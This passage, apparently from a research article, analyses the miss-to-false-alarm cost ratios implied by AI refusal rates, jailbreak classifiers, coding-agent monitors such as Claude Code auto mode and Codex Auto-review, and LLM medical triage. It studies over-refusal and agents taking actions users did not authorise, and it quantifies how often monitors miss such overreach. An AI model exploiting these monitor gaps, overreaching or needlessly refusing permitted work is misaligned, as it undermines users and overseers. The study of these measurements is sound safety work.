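The choice of requests is a more basic problem. Anthropic says these single-turn tests cover clearly harmful and clearly benign requests, and errors on clear-cut cases reveal little about a cost ratio, as Laidlaw and Russell argued.

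Pairs of error rates are more useful for comparing models. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 has fewer over-refusals and fewer harmful responses than Sonnet 5. Changing the threshold for refusing can't reduce both, so Fable 5.1 must be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least among these requests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 has fewer over-refusals than Opus 5 but more harmful responses, so it appears to have a higher threshold for refusing, though its ability to tell the requests apart may also differ.

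OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, compared with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, Astra handles more harmful requests safely and is more helpful on legitimate ones. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The rates are therefore a poor basis for estimating a cost ratio, though they support the claim that discrimination between harmful and legitimate requests improved on difficult cases.

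OpenAI also trained Astra to apply different refusal thresholds to different users. The model can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, and it follows stricter rules for users under 18. The adjustment for flagged users makes sense even with a fixed cost ratio, because their requests are more likely to be harmful. The rules for teenagers suggest a higher cost ratio, since the company's reason is that some risks may affect them more severely. A test that pooled adults, flagged users and teenagers would mix these two reasons.

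### Between refusing and complying

Many responses neither refuse a request nor fully answer it. A chatbot might explain how a poison affects the body but leave out how to make it, or ask why the user wants to know. Gupta and Tanwisuth count only refusals as acting, so they score a safe partial answer to a harmful request as a miss, the same as full instructions.

This can seriously distort the cost ratio. Take a model whose true ratio is 10, and suppose that a partial answer costs a harmless user 30% as much as a refusal and does 10% as much harm as a full answer to a harmful request. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, the expected costs, measured in false alarms, are

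- full answer: 10p
- partial answer: 0.3(1 − p) + p
- refusal: 1 − p.

The model should answer fully when p is below 3.2%, refuse when it is above 41%, and give a partial answer in between. An auditor who counts only refusals as acting would find a threshold of 41% and infer a cost ratio of 1.4. If she also counted partial answers, she would find a threshold of 3.2% and infer a ratio of 30. Neither ratio is close to 10, because both calculations assume the model has two actions when it has three.

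The human rater who checked 105 responses from the three frontier models found more partial answers than refusals, labelling 27 responses as safe help and 21 as refusals. The automated judge classified 15 of those 27 as compliance and 6 as refusals. The rater may have used the safe help label too freely, since 7 of those 15 responses contained no visible refusal or limit. Still, an analysis that counts only refusals would miss much of the caution these models show.

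Clarifying questions were even more common in the full experiment, making up 47.4% of responses under the "clarify" prompts and 32.3% under the others. Operators who use "clarify" prompts may see c rise because clarifying questions replace refusals, even if the model is no more likely to help with harmful requests.

Asking the user a question might also only postpone the error. These tests end after one response, so they don't show whether the model would then help an attacker who claimed a good motive. When Anthropic tested longer conversations, its reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

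The way researchers classify partial refusals can reverse a comparison between models. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, GPT-5.2 predicted its own behaviour with 88.9% accuracy and Llama with 80.0% when partial refusals counted as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's was 79.7%. Llama's score hardly changed because it rarely partially refused, whereas GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often declined one part of a request and helped with another.

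Deciding what counts as a miss also involves a judgement about costs. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flags many such answers as harmful because they contain practical detail, even when they discourage drug use. A public health worker might consider the same answer correct and a flat refusal an error. If Anthropic and the health worker graded the same responses, they would infer different cost ratios for the same model.

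## What cost ratios do the error rates of safety classifiers and monitors imply?

Developers of safety classifiers can usually set a threshold directly, but they rarely choose it from a cost ratio. They tend to follow a rule about accuracy or error rates, and each rule implies a cost ratio.

### What common threshold rules imply

Maximising accuracy implies a cost ratio of 1, as we saw earlier. When harm is rare, the most accurate classifier may flag almost nothing, so many developers maximise the F1 score instead. F1 gives no credit for correct rejections:

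F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

F1 is twice the number of harmful cases flagged, divided by the number of harmful cases plus the number of flagged cases. Flagging one more case with a probability p of harm adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that the best threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach, provided its scores are accurate probabilities. If the highest F1 is 0.8, the break-even probability is 0.4, which implies that a miss counts as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

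In general the ratio is 2/F1 − 1, so a worse classifier implies a higher ratio. An F1 of 0.5 gives 3, and an F1 of 0.2 gives 9. A classifier that can't tell cases apart maximises F1 by flagging everything, which implies a ratio of 100 if 1% of cases are harmful. The decision on one case can also change with the other cases in the batch, which no fixed cost ratio could justify. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a classifier flags an item that has a 10% probability of being positive if it is the most suspicious in its batch, but passes the same item if all the others have a probability of 50%.

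Another common rule is a false-alarm budget. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that screen conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set several thresholds so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows the cost ratios that a 0.1% false-alarm rate implies if scores follow normal distributions with equal variances.

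| Discriminability (d′) | Hit rate | Ratio if 1 in 100 is harmful | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 1.5 | 15 | 153 |
| 3 | 46% | 0.8 | 8.5 | 85 |
| 4 | 82% | 1.3 | 13 | 128 |
| 5 | 97% | 5.2 | 52 | 523 |

If harmful requests become ten times as common and the budget stays the same, the implied ratio falls to about a tenth, as though misses had become less serious. Improving the classifier by raising d′ from 3 to 5 makes the ratio six times higher, because cases at the threshold are then much less likely to be harmful.

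A developer can also weight the two error rates, as Kramár and colleagues did for Gemini's cyberattack probes. They gave false alarms in ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5. Beta is therefore 10 at the best threshold, and the cost ratio is the odds against harm divided by 10. That ratio is about 10 if 1 in 100 requests is harmful, as in the earlier calculation, and about 100 if 1 in 1,000 is.

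The team first gave misses a weight of 1, which implies a ratio five times lower, but raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. For the probe design it selected for further tests, the change reduced misses on short attack prompts from 16.7% to 8.6%, but raised false alarms from 0.2% to 0.7% on ordinary prompts and from 2.0% to 6.7% on innocent security questions. The team adjusted the weights to get acceptable error rates, so the final weights may be weak evidence of how bad it thought a miss was.

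OpenAI comes closer to reasoning from costs with its automated code reviewer. The reviewer should report a possible bug only if the expected benefit of a correct report exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. For example, if a correct report saves 10, checking costs 1 and a false alarm does another 1 in damage, reporting is worthwhile when the probability that the bug is real exceeds 2/11, or 18%. This gives a cost ratio of 4.5. OpenAI calls the balance it actually chose an "opinionated guess" and lets users change it.

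### Published error rates

Developers have published error rates for several deployed systems, but not always for both false alarms and misses. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its weapons classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

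The newer version refused 0.05% of requests in a one-month trial on real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, so some of the refusals may have been justified. There is no comparable miss rate. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, but this counts successful attack strategies, and one strategy might let through many harmful requests.

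False-alarm and miss rates are both available for two monitors of coding agents, Claude Code's auto mode and Auto-review, which does a similar job for OpenAI's agent, Codex. Auto-review decides whether Codex may take an action outside its sandbox, the restricted environment on the user's computer where it works. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. If the users were right to approve them all, its false-alarm rate on that sample was 0.9%.

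| System | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons classifiers, first version | 0.38-point rise in refusals | 4.4% of jailbreaks succeeded |
| Weapons classifiers, newer version | At most about 0.05% of requests | No comparable rate |
| Gemini cyberattack probe | 0.7% of ordinary prompts | 8.6% of short attack prompts |
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% of actions | 17% of real overreaching actions, 5.7% of synthetic data leaks |
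| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% of user-approved actions | 9.7% of synthetic overreaching actions |

### Cost ratios for two coding monitors

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the actions auto mode checks goes beyond what the user authorised. In a million actions, auto mode then catches 830 of the 1,000 unauthorised ones and blocks about 4,000 harmless ones. Using auto mode is better than having no monitor only if a miss is more than about 4.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

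Auto mode's two stages also put an upper limit on the implied cost ratio. The first stage alone would catch 934 overreaching actions but block about 85,000 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 81,000 false alarms but causes 104 more misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at most 778 times as bad as a false alarm (ignoring the cost of running the stage). The signal detection formula gives an estimate of 47 for this ratio.

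| Share of overreaching actions | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 77 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 | 47 | 778 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 48 | 468 | 7,787 |

The first row is probably wrong for the traffic Anthropic tested, 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. If 1 in 100 of those actions had been an overreach, a monitor that catches 83% of overreaches would have blocked at least 83 actions, but auto mode blocked only about 40.

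The miss rate comes from only 52 real overreaching actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that range would put the estimated cost ratio between 34 and 70. The unknown base rate affects the estimate much more than the uncertainty in the miss rate does.

An estimate of 47 means that auto mode treats one missed overreach as being as bad as 47 false alarms, each of which typically makes the agent retry once. That ratio seems too low for a deleted production database, though it may be too high for a deleted scratch file. Some false alarms are also more disruptive than others, because after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user what to do, or ends the task if no user is present.

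For Auto-review, the same formula gives a ratio of about 140 if 1 in 1,000 of the actions it reviews is dangerous, with limits of 10 and about 10,000. The estimate for Anthropic's auto mode was 47, but the dangerous actions in OpenAI's test were synthetic, and using auto mode's results on synthetic data leaks would raise its estimate to 103. The difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI considers misses three times as serious as Anthropic does.

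The two monitors may also face different base rates. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, only 720 of 10,000 actions reached Auto-review, because the rest stayed inside the sandbox. If one of the 10,000 was dangerous and was among those 720, the correct base rate for Auto-review is 1 in 720, which gives a cost ratio of about 100. Using 1 in 10,000 instead would give about 1,400.

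On harder cases, error rates may not imply any cost ratio. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test whose scenarios varied in how much a task affected and how risky its setting was. By this second-hand account, auto mode blocked 27 of 142 overreaching actions (19%) and 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). If those figures are right, its d′ on these cases was about zero, so we can't infer from its errors how it weighs misses against false alarms.

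### Stages in series

If 1 in 1,000 actions is an overreach, an auditor who examined only the error rates of auto mode's first stage would infer a cost ratio of about 1,200, compared with 47 for the whole system.

Both figures can be consistent with the same view of the final errors. A false alarm in the first stage usually costs only a second check. Let h be the chance that the second stage blocks an overreaching action that reaches it, and f the chance that it blocks a harmless one. If the second check is free, passing an overreaching action in the first stage has an expected cost of h × C_miss, because the second stage might have missed it anyway. Sending on a harmless action has an expected cost of f × C_FA. The first stage should therefore use

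first-stage ratio = (h/f) × system ratio.

For auto mode, h is 0.83/0.934, or 0.89, and f is 0.004/0.085, or 0.047, so the first stage's ratio should be about 19 times the system's, or roughly 880. That isn't far from 1,200, given how few overreaching actions were in the test. If the second check has a cost, the first-stage ratio should be lower.

The second stage makes the final decision, so its ratio should match the whole system's. The actions that reach it are much more suspicious, and about 1 in 92 is an overreach. With that base rate and its own error rates, its implied ratio is also about 47.

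Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers work in a similar way. The first stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system refuses 0.05%. Anthropic explains that the first stage can tolerate more false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. An auditor who treated its flags as refusals would count about 110 times as many refusals as the system makes.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a system with two thresholds on the probe's score. It passes requests below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to a language model. The thresholds work like those a doctor might use to decide whether to rule out an illness, defer judgement or diagnose it, and sending a request to the language model corresponds to deferring.

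### Missing evidence about blocked cases

A filter's false-alarm rate is hard to measure because nobody sees what users would have done with the answers to blocked requests, whereas the damage from a harmful request that it lets through may eventually be discovered. A developer who assumes that every block was correct will find no false alarms, and so no lower limit on the cost ratio.

Counting every block as a false alarm causes the opposite error. Auto mode blocked about 40 of the 10,000 real actions in Anthropic's test. If 1 in 1,000 of those actions was an overreach, about 8 of the 40 blocks were probably correct. The false-alarm rate would then be 0.32% instead of 0.4%, and the estimated cost ratio would be 38 instead of 47.

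Misses are hard to count too. The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later. Overreach that nobody noticed isn't in the sample, and if auto mode also tends to miss such actions, its true miss rate is above 17%.

OpenAI treats user approvals as the correct answers, which is reliable only if users pay attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If Codex users are similarly careless, some of Auto-review's apparent false alarms may be correct denials of actions users wrongly approved.

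The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They more likely stopped reading the prompts carefully, which would reduce d′, than came to think that dangerous commands were less serious.

One remedy is a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues ran their one-month trial this way, so reviewers could in principle check the conversations that the classifier would have blocked.

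Reviewing even a small sample of flagged cases would give a lower limit on the cost ratio, without a separate estimate of the base rate. If reviewers check 100 random flags and find 20 harmful requests, a miss must be at least 4 times (80/20) as bad as a false alarm for flagging to be worthwhile. Allowing for sampling error, that limit could be from about 2.5 to 6.5. For a weapons classifier, perhaps only 1 flag in 1,000 is a real threat. The ratio would then have to be at least 999, which may be reasonable if a miss could contribute to mass deaths.

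### Moderators that err in opposite directions

Researchers can avoid one-sided feedback by using test cases with known labels. Hu's *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark released in July 2026, combines seven existing content moderation tests. Each contributed about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. Two small open-weight language models made opposite kinds of error on this benchmark.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | Limits on cost ratio | Estimate |
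|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.9 to 2.0 | 1.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.2 to 1.7 | 0.4 |

The ratios in the table assume that half of all content is harmful, as in the test. They differ much less than the error rates suggest, and their limits overlap, so both models' decisions are consistent with a ratio of 1. Llama flags nearly everything, but its d′ is only 0.4. When the evidence is that weak, even a small preference for one kind of error can justify giving almost every item the same answer.

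Some of the difference between models also comes from how the answers are labelled, not from costs. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and test. In four of them, all involving OLMo or Gemma-2-9B, the swap changed whether false alarms or misses were more common.

Specialised moderation models raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but some missed many harmful items. ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. It may therefore have classified many of these items correctly under that policy, which would make the misses poor evidence of a low cost ratio.

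Hu also calculated which general-purpose model would have the lowest cost at different base rates and cost ratios. When 1% of content is harmful, OLMo has the lowest cost of the models at ratios of 1, 5 and 10, but using no moderator would cost even less. In a stream of 10,000 posts, OLMo would catch about 46 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 970 harmless ones, so it is worth using only at a ratio of at least 21.

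### How reasoning affects a strict false-alarm budget

The choice of threshold rule can also decide which version of a classifier looks better. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning’s Razor*, tested whether language models detect unsafe text better if they write out their reasoning first. For a version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training, reasoning raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, reasoning lowered the hit rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

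This happened because reasoning made the model more confident in its mistakes. In one example, a user asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. As the model reasoned, the probability it assigned to this harmless request being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. When harmless cases score that high, a threshold high enough to exclude them also misses many harmful ones.

With reasoning and its default threshold, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe cases and flagged 15.3% of safe ones. In 100,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, this setting would catch 369 more harmful requests than no reasoning with a 1% false-alarm limit, but it would also flag about 14,200 more harmless ones. It is therefore better only if a miss is at least 38 times as bad as a false alarm.

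The model's scores also don't fit the equal-variance normal curves that the signal detection formula assumes. With reasoning, its d′ is 1.76 at the default threshold but 1.24 at the strict one, so a cost ratio calculated at either threshold could be substantially wrong.

Part of the loss is recoverable. When Chegini and colleagues told the reasoning model QwQ-32B to call text unsafe only if it was at least 90% certain, its hit rate on one test rose from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false alarm rate. On a different task, detecting answers unsupported by their sources, they averaged the model's scores with and without reasoning. The averaged score caught 58.0% of unsupported answers at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with it. Its overall accuracy matched that of reasoning alone.

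## When a model is told the costs, do its decisions follow them?

Nobody knows the true cost ratio of a deployed classifier, so a recovered ratio can't be checked against it. With a language model, an experimenter can supply a ratio to check against by stating the costs in the prompt. If the prompt makes a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm, and the method recovers a ratio near 10, then the model probably followed the stated costs and the method probably works. A single match could be a coincidence, because a model that always acts on a ratio of 10 would produce the same result. Matches at several very different ratios are much harder to explain that way.

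A mismatch is more ambiguous, because the model may not have followed the stated costs, or it may have followed them and the method failed to recover them. When Yamin and colleagues stated costs for diagnoses in May 2026, the recovered cost ratios usually moved in the right direction but by uneven amounts. The failures of a consumer health service prompted a larger test in August.

### Did ChatGPT Health undervalue missed emergencies?

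OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give people health advice, including how urgently to see a doctor. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians. Each had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative had played down the symptoms. The service recommended going to the emergency department in only 31 (48%) of 64 clear emergencies, and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in the other 33.

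In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly, Wilder and Horvitz ask whether the service failed to recognise these emergencies or put too little weight on missing them. They asked several models, including GPT-5-mini, on which the service reportedly ran, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. These probabilities ranked the cases very well (area under the ROC curve of 0.95 to 0.99). When they told GPT-5-mini that a miss was 5 or 10 times as costly as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The researchers conclude that an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals explains much of the service's failure.

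They add two caveats. First, they couldn't reproduce the product, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its system prompt or safeguards. Second, at the same false-alarm rate of about 10%, the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow, a gap that no change of threshold could close.

The conclusion may understate the importance of the second caveat. Assuming normal curves with equal variance, a system with an area of 0.95 would catch about 85% of emergencies at a false-alarm rate of 10%. By this rough calculation, poorer discrimination accounted for most of the service's shortfall. The gap was much smaller when the researchers also counted less clear-cut cases as emergencies.

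In the 576 cases of the main analysis, the service behaved as if misses were worse than false alarms. It correctly referred 31 patients and wrongly referred about 51, which was worthwhile only if a miss was at least 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The signal detection formula gives an estimate of 3.5 for this ratio, and the upper limit is 14. A ratio of 3.5 may still be far too low when a patient is struggling to breathe.

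Asthma cases also accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. All 64 emergencies were versions of four descriptions, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The service's explanations mentioned the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide as a warning sign but then discounted it. That looks more like misjudging the risk than assigning a low cost to misses.

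The test's format also affects the measured miss rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original descriptions to six other models. On the four emergencies, the models missed 17% with the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely, the miss rate rose to 50%. With the same messages and a required letter, it was 21%. In every free-answer miss, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the judges placed in the "24–48 hours" category. An auditor who calculated cost ratios from these miss rates would partly be measuring how the judges converted free answers into letters.

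### Seven stated ratios

The main part of the triage study avoids several of these problems, because it compares each model's decisions with the probabilities that model stated and doesn't need correct labels. The researchers tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini), two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) and two from DeepSeek (V4 Pro and V4 Flash). They ran each model at three levels of reasoning, for 18 configurations in total. The cases were the original 960 plus 288 versions of textbook cases.

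As in the diagnosis study, the researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, and they did not mention costs when asking for the probability. For the decision, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. In one version of this prompt, they gave no priorities. In each of the other seven, they stated a cost ratio of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 5, 10 or 100 and told the model to minimise the expected cost. These ratios correspond to break-even probabilities from 99% down to 1%. The researchers then used a logit model to recover a ratio for each configuration and prompt.

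When no costs were stated, the configurations put moderate to strong weight on avoiding misses. The default cost ratio varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. An operator who changes the reasoning setting to save money may therefore also change how the system trades misses against false alarms. The configurations also differed greatly from one another in how they responded to the stated ratios.

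| Configurations | Response to the stated ratios |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 at every level; GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models with reasoning (9) | Followed them closely over most of the range |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at every level (6) | Moved in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models with little or no reasoning (3) | Hardly moved from a high ratio |

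The study is strong evidence that the method works for the nine configurations in the first row. The recovered ratios followed a known target across a wide range, which would be very unlikely if the stated probabilities had little to do with the decisions.

The researchers also stated the break-even probability itself, for example by telling the model to refer the patient if the probability was at least 0.09. The results were similar, so difficulty converting costs into a threshold can't be the main reason some models failed to follow the request.

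### Two explanations for a mismatch

The Claude models' response is harder to interpret. The table shows the ratios that the method would recover from five hypothetical models.

| Hypothetical model | Stated ratio 0.1 | Stated ratio 1 | Stated ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the costs and reports its beliefs accurately | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Follows the costs but reports odds half as large as it believes | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
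| Follows the costs but hedges its reports, halving the log-odds | 0.32 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Reports accurately but moves only halfway from a default of 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Reports accurately but ignores the costs, with a default of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The model that hedges and the model that moves halfway (on a logarithmic scale) give identical results, although only one of them follows the costs perfectly. Claude's narrow range of recovered ratios is consistent with either.

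The method can also fail at extreme cost ratios if there are no suitable cases. At a stated ratio of 100, a model should refer every patient with a risk above 1%. If the lowest risk it ever reports is 3%, it should refer everyone, and any ratio above about 32 fits those decisions equally well.

A flat response is easier to explain. If a model makes the same decisions at stated cost ratios of 0.01 and 100, it isn't using the costs, unless it is at least 99% sure about every patient. Distorted reports can't explain this, because the decisions themselves haven't changed.

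An auditor can extend this idea into a test that needs no stated probabilities. If a model's beliefs stay fixed, raising the cost of a miss should only make it more likely to act. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four models from 2024, which classified 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. Changing the cost ratio of a miss to a false alarm from 2:1 to 20:1 should push answers towards "high", and changing it from 1:2 to 1:20 should push them towards "low". Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed. In eight of the others, a larger number mostly pushed answers in the same direction, whichever error it applied to.

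Liu and colleagues could tell from every model's internal activations which error the prompt had made more costly, but the models' answers mostly didn't reflect it. As in the diagnosis study, the question may be partly responsible, because a model can take "high risk" as a statement about probability alone.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) applied a similar test to 12 versions of four small open-weight models, which could either answer a factual question or decline. Declining counts as acting here, and a wrong answer is a miss. The prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for declining, so raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 raised the cost ratio from 1 to 9. The models should have declined more often, but they declined 5.5 percentage points less often. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model declined at one value of t but answered at a higher one,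 which no fixed belief could explain.

By contrast, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. Someone who saw only the 91% figure might think the models had become very sensitive to the cost of errors.

Supplying the probability checks this more directly. If a model is given the probability and the costs and still decides wrongly, an inaccurate report of its belief can't fully explain the error. Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Some of them weighted their own view of the answer about as heavily as the supplied probability, so this test doesn't fully isolate the use of costs.

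Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 made them decline only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points more often. So a model that can apply a threshold to a number in the prompt may not apply it to its own uncertainty.

### When the costs change the belief

So far we have assumed that telling a model the costs doesn't change its beliefs. It shouldn't, because a patient is no more likely to be ill when missing the illness costs more. But suppose a model reports a 20% risk, is then told that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and doesn't act. It should have acted, because 20% is above the break-even probability of 9.1%.

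The model may still put the probability at 20% and have misapplied the costs, or it may have lowered its estimate to, say, 5% and applied them correctly. An auditor who has only the first report will infer a cost ratio below 4 in both cases. To tell them apart, she needs the model to report its probability again when it gives its decision.

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues used this approach on six small open-weight models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They wrote 200 cases from 20 datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and education. They first asked each model for a probability five times and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they added the costs and asked for a probability and a decision together.

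The five cost pairs gave ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 1, 5 and 10. The researchers expressed each pair in eight ways, including as an insurance premium, a bet, a guaranteed payment and a plain ratio. With two repetitions, this made 16,000 decisions for each style of prompt.

Both kinds of failure were common. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Random choices would contradict it half the time. The costs also shifted the reported probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than sampling noise could explain. When the three best models wrote out their reasoning, only 5% to 8% of their decisions contradicted the probability. The triage study similarly found that several models followed stated costs only when they reasoned.

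The researchers then fine-tuned each model on examples that paired its own original probability with the decision that minimised expected cost at that probability. For models trained to answer directly, the excess shift in belief fell to between 2 and 12 points. Models trained to reason before answering made the most coherent decisions. Three of them misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs were described in a way they had seen in training.

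The training carried over well to new subjects but less well to new descriptions of the costs. When the researchers left a whole type of description out of training, such as bets and trades, the models trained to answer directly still misapplied the costs in 16% to 43% of cases. A ratio inferred from a prompt with the wording "ten times as costly" may therefore not hold when an operator describes the same trade-off as an insurance decision.

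Larger deployed models can also report different probabilities when the stated costs change. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) studied four systems that accept or reject software patches. Rejecting counts as acting, and accepting a patch that fails its tests is a miss. For each of 360 software issues, the researchers had one patch that passed and one that failed. When they raised the stated cost ratio from 1 to 10 and changed the stated threshold to match, the reported probabilities of failure changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. For three of the four systems, this was clearly more than the variation between repeated runs.

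The researchers measured the cost per issue in units of one false alarm, so rejecting both patches costs 1. They compared each system's decisions with those of a short program that applied the correct threshold to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt.

| System | Cost of its own decisions | Cost with the program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 1.01 |
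| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 1.08 |

All four systems did worse than rejecting everything. GPT-5.5's figure means that it accepted between 27% and 37% of the failing patches, although each one cost as much as ten false alarms. (The program did better mainly by rejecting almost everything.)

Even so, the decisions of Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 agreed with the probabilities they reported in the same responses 98%, 88% and 97% of the time. An auditor who used those probabilities could easily conclude that the systems had followed the stated ratio of 10. In some cases the reported probability may not have been a belief. In 37 of 80 cases where a separate monitor had raised no warning about a patch, Mistral reported exactly the threshold printed in the prompt. It never reported that number in 80 matched cases where the prompt didn't contain it.

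Asking for the probability separately, as the triage study did, avoids this problem, but if the model's belief shifts when it makes the decision, the shift looks like a failure to follow the costs. Asking both separately and at the time of the decision shows whether the belief has shifted.

### When a cost is missing

A model can follow stated costs only if the prompt gives all of them. Yamin and colleagues tested whether their six small models detected a missing cost. In half the cases, they removed the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss, or both, and substituted an irrelevant detail of about the same length. For a student at risk of dropping out, for example, the prompt might give how long extra support takes to arrange but not its cost. The correct response is to report a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

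Without reasoning, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases, below the 50% they would have scored by always answering that nothing was missing. When a model decides despite a missing weight, its decision reflects a default weight that the operator didn't choose.

Fine-tuning raised this accuracy to 85% for one of the Gemma models and at least 93% for the other five. The same models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of complete cases. Results improved when one model checked for missing costs and another made the decision. For five of the six models, this combination gave the right overall response 88% to 99% of the time.

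### Answering or declining

Models that follow stated costs in one task may ignore them in another. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, a correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated penalty, so the penalty was the cost ratio. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 barely changed how often the models declined. One of these models was GPT-5-mini, which followed stated ratios closely in triage when it reasoned. On a very hard set of questions with penalties of 10 or more, only 26% of GPT-5-mini's decisions were optimal given its own stated confidence.

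*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes the same flat response in 11 leading models and suggests that it occurs because common training methods give a model no more credit for declining than for answering wrongly. The choice between "yes" and "no" in triage may be easier to influence, because both are ordinary answers.

In these tests, every wrong answer carries the same penalty. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the cost by question, so that a wrong drug dose counts for more than a slip in practice algebra. A model should decline half of the benchmark's 15,000 questions because they lack information or rest on a false premise. Language models compared the questions in groups of four and judged which error would do the most harm and which the least, and the researchers turned these judgements into a cost, L, for each question. The resulting ranking had a correlation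 of 0.71 with a ranking from 25 human annotators.

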